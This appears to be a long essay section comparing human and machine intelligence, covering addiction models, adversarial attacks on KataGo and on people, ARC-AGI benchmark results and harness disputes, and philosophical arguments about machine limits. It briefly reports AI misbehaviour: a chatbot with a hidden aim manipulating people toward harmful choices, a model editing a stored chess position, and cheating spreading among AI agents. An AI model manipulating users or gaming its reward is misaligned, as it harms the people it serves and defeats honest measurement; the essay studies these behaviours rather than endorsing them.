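In 1983, Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported that male jewel beetles in Western Australia were trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. Like female beetles, the bottles were large, brown and shiny with small bumps. The males persisted, and ants attacked one of them while it was on a bottle. Biologists use the term supernormal stimulus for an artificial object that triggers an instinct more strongly than the real thing. The males' preference for these features had worked well for most of the species' history because there were no bottles. This is a failure under distribution shift, much like that of the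 agent that learned to run right because the coin had always been on the right.

Addictive drugs are different because they act on the reward system directly. Cocaine, for instance, stops cells from taking dopamine back up after they release it. In 2004, David Redish proposed a way to represent this in temporal-difference learning. Normally the prediction error shrinks to zero as a reward becomes familiar. Redish added a drug effect *D* that learning cannot cancel:

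$$\delta = \max\big(r + \gamma V(s') - V(s) + D,\; D\big)$$

With a learning rate of 0.5, the value of a tone that predicts one unit of juice rises towards 1 and levels off. If *D* is 0.5, every dose of the drug raises the value of whatever led to it by at least 0.25. After 20 doses the value is at least 5, and it keeps growing. This is more like a model editing the file that stores a chess position than like a beetle's mistake, because the signal rises without the achievement it is supposed to measure.

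Redish's formula is too simple. Leigh Panlilio and colleagues (2007) tested it on rats that already knew a tone meant cocaine. When the researchers added a light, these rats learned less about it than rats without that experience, as happens with ordinary rewards once they are no longer surprising. The formula predicts that the light would keep gaining value. People also recover from addiction more often than we would expect if a drug's value grew forever. Lee Robins found that only about one in twenty US soldiers who had been addicts in Vietnam became addicted again in their first year at home.

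People can usually learn to avoid a trick once someone explains it, but this is much harder when the trick acts on the brain's reward system. Many smokers know what nicotine does and want to quit, but keep smoking.

### Unequal access to the victim

People who attack a machine have large advantages over people who attack a person. According to *Human games*, the ring attacker trained for 545 million steps, all against opponents with frozen weights. Dezfouli and colleagues built their model from about 100 choices by each of 484 people. Their adversary could practise on that model hundreds of thousands of times, but its success rate fell from 76% on the model to 70% on real people.

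Copies of a program also share every weakness, so a trick that beats one copy of KataGo beats them all. People differ, so a trick that works on one person may fail on the next. George, Iyer and colleagues studied the same kinds of adversary in *Attractor Inversion* and found that 36% of people resisted. The resistant people had started out nearly indifferent between the options, so an attacker could partly predict who would be vulnerable.

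The evidence is mixed on whether people are also protected by their ability to notice a trick, remember it and adapt. In the reward competition, the winning rule's influence grew through most of the 100 choices, so people did not gradually see through it.

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people discussed imaginary decisions with a chatbot. In emotional dilemmas, people switched to a harmful option in 42% of cases after talking to a chatbot with a hidden aim, versus 13% with a neutral one. Only about 8% of those who talked to the chatbot with the hidden aim mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, though nobody had asked them directly.

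Warnings help a great deal. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that pointed out manipulative tactics during a conversation. People's beliefs moved 3.3 points out of 100 in the direction the chatbot was pushing when they used this interface, compared with 15.3 points without it. People may therefore be better at using an explanation than at spotting manipulation on their own.

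Human vision seems harder to fool than machine vision, but probably a good part of that gap exists because researchers can examine a network's internals more fully than a brain's. When they used better models to guide their search, they found much larger weaknesses in people, and when they attacked visual neurons directly, the neurons were about as fragile as robustly trained networks. However, those networks became more robust by training on adversarial images, which children don't need to do.

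Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, argue that machines can be fooled mainly because their concepts are far too broad. They searched for small pictures that an ordinary network classified as, for example, "cat" with at least 90% confidence. Each picture had 3,072 colour values, and the accepted pictures varied in about 3,060 independent ways, whereas photographs of real cats vary in only about 20. Many of the accepted pictures look like pure noise to a person. A set that broad fills almost the whole space of possible pictures, so any photograph of a dog is close to something the network classifies as a cat. Among the 18 networks they compared, those with narrower concepts were harder to fool, but even the best had concepts much broader than the range of natural photographs.

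This comparison favours people somewhat. The researchers searched for every strange picture the network would accept, but counted only photographs for people. A person would also accept a picture of a cat with faint speckles in any of thousands of arrangements, and nobody can search a brain for stranger cases in the same way. The link between narrow concepts and robustness in networks is better evidence because it does not depend on what people would accept.

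The Go results distinguish the two explanations more clearly. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* reports that new attackers kept beating versions of KataGo retrained on attacks, using rings of different shapes. Retraining should have solved the problem if KataGo's only disadvantage were that it can't remember an attack. An amateur can deal with all of these shapes using one idea, capturing the stones inside the ring.

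People may have undiscovered blind spots in Go, because nobody has trained an attacker over millions of games against an amateur who forgets each one. But the ring attacks kept working even when the opponent could learn from earlier attacks. Researchers found KataGo's weakness because they could test it in a way that they can't test people. The weakness was so hard to remove because KataGo lacked a general concept.

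## Can current AI systems learn games they have never seen?

François Chollet thinks a test of intelligence should measure how well a player copes with something new, which is where KataGo did worse than an amateur. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because engineers can buy skill with enough practice data or write it in by hand. In a much simplified form, his formula for intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills is

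$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average over tasks of}\ \frac{\text{difficulty of generalising}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

The top of the fraction is larger when a task differs more from anything the learner has met before. Suppose two programs reach the same level at a game that is equally unfamiliar to both. Both start with 1 unit of prior knowledge, but one practises for 9 units and the other for 99. On this measure, the first is ten times as intelligent.

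By this standard, KataGo is extremely skilled but not very intelligent. Not everyone will accept that, since someone who needs a good Go player or accountant cares about what the candidate can do, not how quickly they learned it. The formula is also hard to apply, because nobody can measure how much prior knowledge a human brain or a language model contains. Chollet therefore designed tests in which prior knowledge helps as little as possible.

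### Coloured grids

The first of these tests, now called ARC-AGI-1, appeared in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test-taker has to apply the same rule to a new grid. In an easy task, the rule might be to fill every closed outline with yellow. The tasks require only basic ideas about objects and shapes, and each has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help.

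People find this easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two testers scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks. Machines did much worse for years, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and Mike Knoop founded to run the tests. The winner of a 2020 contest scored about 20% by trying huge numbers of combinations of handwritten operations. Language models that answered without reasoning step by step also did badly, however large they were.

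By 2024 the best contest entry scored 53.5%. In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes how the winning teams used language models. Some made extra practice tasks out of the public ones. Some also made variations of the few examples in each task and briefly trained the model on them, so the weights changed for each task. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, 2024) reports that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% that December, and 87.5% with much more computing power.

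ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It has the same format as the first test, but its rules involve more steps, and people take about 300 seconds per task instead of 30. On this test, o3's score fell to 3%, and the best entry in that year's contest reached 24%. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5% on the first test (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026).

### Games without instructions

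ARC-AGI-3, which launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Each game uses some of these controls: five keys, an undo button and cell selection. Nothing explains the controls, the rules or the goal. The designers also avoided letters, numbers and familiar visual cues, such as a picture of a key or green for "go".

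In one of the public games, one button rotates a bucket and another dips it in paint. The player has to work out that the aim is to copy a pattern at the top left. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. Random play sometimes wins the first level but should almost never win the others.

The foundation often says that people can solve 100% of the games. This means that somebody has solved each one, although a typical tester did not finish them all. Ten members of the public tried every game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them finished. The selection also favours people, because the designers revised or dropped games that people found too hard and did nothing similar for machines.

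An AI's score depends on action efficiency, which is how few moves it needs compared with people. The score for a level is

$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{\text{person's actions}}{\text{AI's actions}}\right)^2$$

If the median person who finished a level needed 10 actions and the AI needs 100, the AI scores (10/100)² = 1% on that level. Credit for using fewer actions than that person is capped, and the AI scores zero on any level it does not finish. Later levels count for more, so in a game of five levels the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15.

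These rules make a low percentage easy to misread. An AI that finishes every level but takes twice as many actions as people scores 25%. One that matches people on the first three of five levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. The Decoder pointed out at the launch that the "100%" for people and the percentage for an AI are on different scales. OpenAI later estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

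The scoring also favours machines in one way, because it counts only moves. An AI can think for any length of time before each one.

### From under 1% to 100%

Claude Opus 4.6, the best model at the launch, scored 0.50%. An AI that won only the first level of every five-level game, in twice as many moves as people, would have scored about 1.7%. The winner of a 2025 preview contest scored 12.58% on three hidden games with a small network that learned which actions would change the screen. The network relied on wide exploration to find a winning combination by chance, so this was not a very intelligent way to play in Chollet's sense either.

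ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings of two slightly later models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The models usually noticed what a button did but didn't manage to use this to understand the game. Claude Opus 4.7 had discovered both the rotation and the paint in the bucket game by its sixth step, but never connected the two. Both models also mistook some new games for old ones, such as Tetris or Frogger, and wasted moves testing rules that didn't apply.

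A model could win a level without understanding it. In one game, Opus 4.7 won the first level in 37 moves while working from the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing shapes into matching places, but the model kept the same theory and never recovered.

Scores then rose very quickly. The table gives results on the private games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models.

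| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

The November scores appear in two reviews by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

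According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. Buntz (2026), writing in the trade magazine *R&D World*, reports that it needed 51.7% fewer moves per level on average. Both figures come from runs with the harness that preserves the model's reasoning.

This is a remarkable reversal in six months, but making a move takes people less effort than thinking one through. Testers had about 20 minutes per game and earned a $5 bonus for finishing it, with nothing extra for using fewer moves, so it made sense to press a button to see what happened. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while the foundation paid its testers roughly $13 to $21 per game.

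### Was the model's memory switched off?

The table's two columns are the subject of a dispute about how much of the score is due to the model. The dispute began in July with OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI found it strange that GPT-5.6 Sol had settled the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, yet scored 7.8% on simple puzzle games.

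It blamed two features of the official harness. After every move, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning and kept only a record of past moves and brief notes, so the model had to work the game out again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A screen has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, so the model could see at most about 42 screens, while people need about 50 moves for one of the longer levels.

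When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize had good reasons for using a plain harness. Researchers at Duke University built a harness with a few of the public games in mind, and it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0.0% on another. Such a score partly measures the intelligence of the people who built the harness. To demonstrate this, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

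Chollet nevertheless accepted much of OpenAI's case. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he still rules out harnesses that are made for the test or contain knowledge of its format, but he allows general settings that any customer can use, as long as companies report the settings and the cost. When Astra came out in September, ARC Prize published results from both kinds of harness.

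TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues the opposite. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do whatever people can.) TNW's best evidence is that Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness with reasoning set to "none", but 62.7% in the standard harness with reasoning set to maximum. TNW also criticises news reports, including its own, for comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Astra's comparable score is the 62.7%.

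TNW is right about the comparison, but the harness cannot explain the whole result. Sol had the same two settings in July and reached only 38.3%, on public games that the foundation describes as easier. The settings give the model back what it has already seen and thought, without any advice about how to play. A person who forgot every thought after each move and had to rely on notes would play worse too, yet we still credit people with normal memory for how well they play.

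The 96.7% figure raises a different problem for OpenAI's explanation. A model with its reasoning switched off has little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the improvement probably came from something else, perhaps a fuller record of earlier moves.

The standard harness still tests whether a model knows what to write down, which is a useful ability. It carries the model's whole visible reply forward to the next turn, so Sol could have taken better notes. Claude Fable 5.2's 79% suggests that models are improving at this. But when asking whether a machine can learn an unfamiliar game, it is fair to count a general-purpose memory as part of the machine, just as we count a person's memory as part of the person.

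### Rules in the model's own notation

ARC Prize also found that Astra turned each unfamiliar game into what the foundation calls a compact symbolic world model. Astra wrote the game's workings as logical rules and created its own shorthand to track positions and plan moves.

Suppose a model playing a game like the one with the bucket has recorded that one button turns the bucket by 90° and another paints whichever side faces it. If the side that needs paint faces the opposite way, the model can work out that it should turn the bucket twice and then paint. It has made no moves yet, so this planning does not count against its score. The spring models had failed at this step because they identified what individual buttons did but did not combine the effects into rules they could plan with.

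Earlier programs that learned games quickly also used explicit rules. Astra produced its own notation, whereas people had supplied the basic vocabulary of objects and causes for EMPA and Kansky's *Breakout* program.

Some engineers now tell models to work this way. NVIDIA describes an agent that is given 45 lines of guidance and writes its model of each game as a set of Python programs. It scored 85.1% for less than $20 per game, which is about what a human tester costs. Because the model is code, the agent can run it, compare the predicted screen with the real one, and correct the code when they differ.

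However, a system can win without explicit programs. A second NVIDIA system, AVO, deliberately avoids them, instead interacting with the game directly and concentrating on preserving what it has learned. With Claude Opus 5, it cleared every public game. Extra tools can even make a system play worse, as one team in the 2026 contest found when it gave hand-crafted tools to a small open model that writes code. ARC Prize reports that the model played better when it improvised.

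The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks need to be combined with symbols, meaning explicit rules and variables like those in algebra or computer code. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), he credited much of the recent progress to symbolic tools such as code interpreters rather than to larger networks. He wrote this before ARC-AGI-3 launched, but Astra's success fits part of his argument, because explicit rules do seem to help in an unfamiliar game. The rest fits less well, because ARC Prize's official test supplies no tools, and a trained network produced the rules and shorthand without anyone building a symbolic component for these games.

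### Practice on similar puzzles

A high score might also come from training on tasks very similar to those on the test. Marcus raised this objection to o3's result in 2024, because OpenAI had trained the model on public ARC tasks and people don't need that preparation.

Keeping the test questions secret does not solve the problem. In its paper, the foundation explains how a developer could still prepare a model for them. The model generates new tasks in the style of the test and tries to solve them, a program checks the answers, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers. After millions of such tasks, a secret question may closely resemble one from training.

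The foundation believes that this happened with the first two tests, whether or not anyone intended it. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3, given grids of numbers, wrote in its reasoning that 3 meant green and 6 meant magenta. ARC tasks use this colour code, but the prompt mentioned neither colours nor ARC. Gemini's training data must have included ARC material, although this does not show how much that material contributed to its score.

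For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation kept 110 of the 135 games private and made them different from the public ones. Developers could still generate games of the same type to train on. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic did not explain Opus 5's sudden improvement, and considers targeted training a plausible factor. Astra's gain was also oddly narrow. TNW reports that Astra scored 61 on a broad index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, the same as the model it replaced. This is only weak evidence of targeted training, because a model could get much better at exploring games without improving on tests of knowledge or coding.

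Even if Astra had practiced on similar games, its solutions would still be real, because it would have had to work out each private game. People also bring years of practice to new games, as Dubey's disguised games showed. But practice is in the denominator of Chollet's fraction. If Astra had trained on millions of similar games, its intelligence by his definition would be lower than its score suggests, and its skill might not carry over to other kinds of games.

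Mitchell's more general concern is that a correct answer does not show how a system reached it. She recommends borrowing methods from psychologists who study babies and animals. These psychologists cannot rely on their subjects' explanations either, so they vary an experiment until they have ruled out simpler accounts of the behaviour.

With Claas Beger and others, she applied this to ARC-style puzzles in *Do AI Models Perform Human-Like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025). They asked models for the rule behind each answer as well as the answer. Given the grids as text, some models matched people's accuracy, but their rules relied on superficial shortcuts much more often than people's did. When the models were given pictures instead, their accuracy fell sharply, though they often described the right rule and then failed to apply it. Accuracy alone can therefore overstate a model's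 abstract reasoning when the puzzles are text and understate it when they are pictures.

The level that Opus 4.7 won with a false theory about teleporting illustrates the first problem. ARC-AGI-3 partly protects against this because later levels depend on understanding the earlier ones, so a false theory that happens to win one level is unlikely to keep working through every level of nearly every game. Astra's near-perfect score is hard to explain without a good grasp of how these games work. But the games are small, predictable worlds with a definite way to win, and ARC Prize says that it is "not claiming that it is AGI".

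### Games people play for fun

Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) used a much wider range of games in *AI GAMESTORE*. They argue that the games people have invented for one another call on most human abilities, so a general intelligence should be able to learn any of them. They started from popular games in Apple's App Store and on Steam, an online shop for computer games. A language model wrote simplified versions, and the researchers played them and asked for corrections until they worked.

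The researchers recruited 106 people, who each played ten of the resulting 100 games for two minutes per game. Seven models from 2025, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, played every game three times. Unlike the players in ARC-AGI-3, the models received a description of each game.

The best model scored 8.5% of the human median. This does not mean that it scored about 8.5% on a typical game, because the researchers used a geometric mean, which very low scores pull down sharply. They set the median person's score on each game to 100 and counted anything below 1 as 1. Suppose a model scores 1 on 35 games and 27 on the other 65. Its overall score is

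$$1^{0.35} \times 27^{0.65} \approx 8.5$$

although its ordinary average would be about 18. The real results had a similar shape. Models got almost nowhere on 30% to 40% of the games, and on most of the rest they scored between 10% and 30% of the human level. They beat the median person on a few easy games.

Many of these games keep moving while the player thinks, and the models were too slow to keep up. The researchers therefore paused the game after every second of play. During each pause, a model could think for as long as it needed, but it had to choose all its key presses for the next second before play resumed. A person who jumps too early can correct the jump in mid-air, whereas a model would not see the mistake until the next pause. With the pauses, many models took at least 20 minutes to play a two-minute game.

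This handicap does not seem to explain most of the gap. When Ying and colleagues looked only at games that don't depend much on quick coordination, such as puzzles and turn-based strategy games, the models did about as badly as they did overall. The models had the most trouble with games that require memory, planning or working out how the game behaves.

The ARC-AGI-3 dispute gives another reason for caution about these scores. The harness in this experiment also gave the models only recent screenshots, recent actions and a notepad to remember the game by, so it may have caused some of their trouble with memory. The models are also old by current standards. GPT-5.4, a later version of the best-known model tested, scored 0.20% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, six months before Astra's results.

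Newer evidence from commercial games is less systematic. OpenAI lists several that GPT-5.6 Sol has beaten, including *Pokémon FireRed* and a randomly generated challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out after the model's training cutoff. These examples show that a model can handle a long and unfamiliar commercial game, but they do not compare its first attempts with people's. Both games also wait for the player to move, as ARC-AGI-3 does. Astra's results therefore make it likely that current models would do much better than 8.5% on the slower games in Ying's collection, but give much less reason to expect this on the fast ones.

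## Is there a reason in principle why machines could not match the brain?

To know whether there is some ability that machines will never have, we would need an argument about what computers can do in principle, rather than evidence of rapid progress on unfamiliar games. Philosophers, mathematicians and neuroscientists have offered several such arguments.

### A program that copies the physics

The usual argument that machines could match the brain starts from physics. The brain is a physical system, so whatever a person says or does results from physical processes in the brain, the body and their surroundings. A computer can calculate physical processes as accurately as necessary. If it simulated a brain accurately enough and gave the simulation the same information a person's senses provide, the simulation's answers would be as intelligent as the person's. So at least one program can do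 what the brain does.

It may seem odd that a machine working in separate steps could copy something that changes smoothly. Take the voltage of a nerve cell. After a small disturbance, the voltage *V* above its resting level fades roughly according to

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = -\frac{V}{\tau}$$

Suppose *V* starts at 10 millivolts and *τ* is 20 milliseconds. After 20 milliseconds, the exact answer is 3.68 millivolts. A program that updates the voltage every 10 milliseconds gets 2.50, one that updates it every millisecond gets 3.58, and one that updates it every tenth of a millisecond gets 3.67. Smaller steps bring the result as close to the exact answer as desired.

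Whole cells are much more complicated than this equation, but computers can imitate them too. David Beniaguev and colleagues (2021) trained artificial networks that reproduced the output of a detailed model of one cell from the cortex. The networks needed five to eight layers to do this, so a brain cell does far more than one artificial unit.

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), object that the brain is too complex for any mathematical model to capture well enough. Small errors in a simulated brain would indeed grow, and it would soon stop matching the person it was copied from. But the program only has to think as well as a person, not predict a particular person's thoughts. Similarly, a weather model can produce realistic weather even though it can't predict next month's rain.

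The argument doesn't show that anyone could find the program, that training today's kinds of network would lead to it, or that running it would be practical. Updating 100 trillion synapses every tenth of a millisecond takes 10¹⁸ updates a second, which would occupy one of the largest supercomputers of the mid-2020s even if each update were a single operation. However, a machine may not need to copy the brain to match it, just as KataGo plays Go without copying a professional's neurons.

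It also assumes that all the physics that matters to the brain is computable. The known laws of physics give little reason to doubt this, but the physicist Roger Penrose doubts it because of a theorem in logic.

### Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them, so a computer could list every theorem. In 1931, Kurt Gödel showed how to construct, for any such system that includes basic arithmetic, a statement *G* that amounts to "this statement cannot be proved in the system". If the system proved *G*, then *G* would be false. So if the system proves only true statements, it can't prove *G*, and *G* is therefore true.

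In 1961, the philosopher J. R. Lucas used Gödel's incompleteness theorem against the idea that minds are machines. He argued that any machine that reasons is a formal system in physical form, so there is a statement that it can't prove but that a person looking at it from outside can see is true. He concluded that no machine is a complete model of the mind.

Penrose later turned the argument on the reasoner's own mind. Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* quotes a summary of his version, which runs roughly as follows:

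1. Suppose that a formal system *F* captures all my powers of reasoning.
2. I know that my reasoning is sound, so *F* is sound. So is *F′*, which is *F* plus the assumption that I am *F*.
3. I therefore know that the Gödel statement of *F′* is true.
4. But *F′* can't prove that statement, although it should be able to prove whatever I can work out from the same assumption. This is a contradiction, so no formal system captures my reasoning.

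Penrose concluded that the brain must use some physical process that no computer can calculate. He expects a future extension of quantum physics to describe this process.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* lists consistency as the first objection. Gödel's proof shows only that *G* is true if the system is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its opposite. A computer can prove that conditional too. To conclude that *G* is true, a person has to know that the system is consistent, which is often hard. Gottlob Frege, one of the greatest logicians, spent years building arithmetic on axioms that seemed obviously true. In 1902, Bertrand Russell wrote to him with a contradiction that followed from them. If Frege could be wrong about a few of his own axioms, nobody can be sure about a system that describes an entire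 human mind. Penrose's claim to know that his own reasoning is sound is therefore the weakest step in his argument.

C. H. Whiteley gave a shorter reply in 1962, using the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas can't say so without contradicting himself. A machine's inability to prove its Gödel statement doesn't make it inferior to us any more than this limit makes Lucas's mind inferior to other people's.

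Paul Benacerraf argued in 1967 that Lucas could establish at most that, if I am a machine, I can't know which one. Gödel was sympathetic to the idea that minds surpass machines, but he thought his theorems proved only that either this is true or there are mathematical problems no human could ever solve.

The theorem also applies only to systems that never contradict themselves. Mathematicians make mistakes and correct them later, and a program that guesses, checks and revises can do the same. So the argument gives no good reason to think the brain does anything uncomputable, and Penrose has no independent evidence of a physical process that does.

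### Skill without rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus began criticising AI in the 1960s on non-mathematical grounds. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he attacked the assumption that intelligence consists of applying rules to facts.

Dreyfus argued that every rule needs a further rule about when to use it, and that experts escape this regress because they don't work from rules. A learner driver might have a rule for changing gear at a certain speed. The rule is wrong on a steep hill, so the learner needs another rule about hills, which is wrong when the road is icy, and so on. An experienced driver hears the engine straining and changes gear. Dreyfus thought people can do this because they have bodies, needs and a situation they are already dealing with, which makes a few things stand out as relevant. A computer, he argued, has only a list of facts, with nothing to make one matter more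 than another.

This was a very good criticism of the AI of his time. The hand-written approach had trouble with common sense, and expert knowledge proved hard to put into rules. But the criticism is much less of a problem for learning machines. KataGo's judgement, for example, comes from practice, much as an expert's does.

Dreyfus anticipated this reply in 1988, when he and his brother Stuart wrote that a neural network might learn without rules but still generalise differently from us. Any set of examples fits many patterns, and they thought a network would learn the same ones as people only if it shared our needs, emotions and kind of body. The agent that ran past the coin illustrates how a network can learn a different pattern.

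Language models are evidence against the need for a body, since they interpret most everyday requests as people intend, although they have never driven a car or felt hungry. They learned this from text written by people with bodies, so Dreyfus could say that they depend on our sense of what matters. Even if he were right that a machine requires a body and needs, engineers could give them to a robot, so his argument doesn't show that machines could not match the brain.

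### Chemistry and emotion

Olkowski argues that the feelings that guide thought come from the brainstem, a much older part of the brain, rather than from the cortex, which handles reasoning and language. She draws on the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who traced fear, rage, play and other basic emotions to the brain's older regions, and on Mark Solms, who thinks feelings let an animal find its way through new situations. This is part of her case that binary logic can't capture the brain's slow, chemical, body-wide signalling.

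A computer can represent graded signals in the brain, such as hormone levels, even though each of its circuits is either on or off. Eight on/off values together distinguish 256 levels, and 32 distinguish more than four billion. Hormone levels also change slowly, which makes them easier to simulate than faster signals. Including the rest of the body would make the simulation larger, but not impossible.

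The philosopher John Searle made famous a more serious objection, that a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet. Perhaps simulated fear would not frighten anyone either. The objection matters for consciousness but much less for capability, because a simulation of someone multiplying 7 by 8 still produces 56. A simulation of the quick evaluation that Damasio described could likewise guide decisions.

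Solms's own evidence also separates feeling from intelligence. Olkowski quotes him as saying that people can be conscious without any cortex. Some children born with almost no cortex smile, laugh and cry, but they can't speak or solve problems. If they are conscious, consciousness alone is not enough for the abilities that people compare with those of machines.

### Intelligence between people

Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, object to any comparison between a machine and one person. They argue that even our best ideas depend on shared language, cooperation and knowledge built up over generations, while AI systems process information in isolation. They add that models learn from a narrow part of humanity, because about 80% of online content is in just ten of more than 7,000 languages.

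People rely on culture to make advances such as calculus, and machines benefit from culture too, since language models train on text that comes from the cooperation of billions of people. AI agents also work in teams and learn from each other, as the spread of cheating in Vaid's experiment showed.

Rodriguez Louro and Rodger warn that models trained on other models' output will amplify their own errors. This can happen, but KataGo learned successfully by playing against itself because the rules of Go determined who had won. Ethics and literature have no such rules for judging results, so machines may depend on human judgement for longer in those fields. The two researchers say only that there is no evidence that machines can take part in collective thought, which leaves open whether they could.

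### A proof that learning can't find the program?

Even if a program equal to the brain exists, training might never find it. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved that, for all practical purposes, it never will. They call creating human-like minds in this way "intrinsically computationally intractable". They accept that thought may be a form of computation, but quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are also possible in principle.

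A problem is intractable if the work it takes grows explosively as the problem gets larger. Suppose one method takes *n*² steps for a problem of size *n*, and another takes 2ⁿ. When *n* is 100, the first method takes 10,000 steps, which a computer running a billion steps a second would finish in 10 microseconds. The second would take the same computer about 40 trillion years.

The proof imagines an engineer called Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from examples of what people do. She has perfect data, consisting of situations *s* paired with human behaviour, and can use any learning method, including those that nobody has invented yet. Her program *A* must also fit into a limited amount of memory. It succeeds if

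$$\Pr\big[A(s) \in B_s\big] \ge \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n)$$

Here *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, *Bₛ* contains those that a person might show in situation *s*, and *n* is the number of bits needed to describe the situation. The fraction is the chance of guessing a human-like behaviour, and *ε* is a small margin that may shrink as *n* grows, but not too fast. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours, and 50 are human-like in any given situation. Guessing then succeeds 5% of the time. If *ε* is 1/*n*² and *n* is 100, Dr Ingenia's program has to succeed only 5.01% of the time. She doesn't have to find such a program every time she tries.

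The proof connects her task to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The problem is to look at examples that each pair a string of bits with a yes or a no, and decide whether some short program predicts every answer or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. Telling them apart can be hard because, for instance, each answer might come from encrypting the string with a secret key. A short program containing the key would then predict every answer, even though the answers look random to anyone without it. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the general problem is intractable, given standard assumptions in computer science.

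Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. She could give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, test the resulting program on new ones, and repeat this several times. If the best program clearly beat a coin toss, a perfect program must exist; otherwise, almost certainly none does. She would have solved an intractable problem quickly, which is a contradiction. Van Rooij's team conclude that no fast learning method exists, and that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" of a human mind.

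The problem with the proof is what it assumes about the data. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) argues that the proof starts with data about human behaviour but then allows any data that a computer can generate efficiently. Dr Ingenia's method therefore has to work on encrypted bits as well as on conversations. A method could be excellent at learning what people do but useless on encrypted bits, and such a method would not lead to the proof's contradiction. The theorem shows that no method can learn everything quickly, which computer scientists already knew.

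Guerzhoy tests this by replacing human behaviour with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that learning to classify the photographs is intractable. But neural networks have classified them well since 2012. The same reasoning would also rule out learning whether a picture is brighter or darker than average grey, which is a trivial task.

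Dr Ingenia's target is so low that a simple program could meet it. Suppose one situation in a hundred is a greeting. A program that answers greetings suitably and guesses otherwise would be easy to write, and it would succeed in 1% + 99% × 5% = 5.95% of situations, well above the required 5.01%. It would still meet the target as situations grew more complex, provided greetings did not become vanishingly rare. The theorem therefore can't be true of ordinary human behaviour, only of arbitrary data.

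Human behaviour has a lot of structure. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly follow grammar. A learning method can exploit structure if it has a suitable inductive bias, meaning a built-in preference for some patterns over others. Convolutional networks, for instance, learn pictures more easily because they focus on neighbouring points.

One might repair the argument by saying that people can carry out any algorithm, including encryption, so some of their behaviour must be unlearnable. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this in their heads. They usually need pen and paper, and data that includes their written working is much easier to learn from. If the data leaves out a secret key, no other person could predict the result either.

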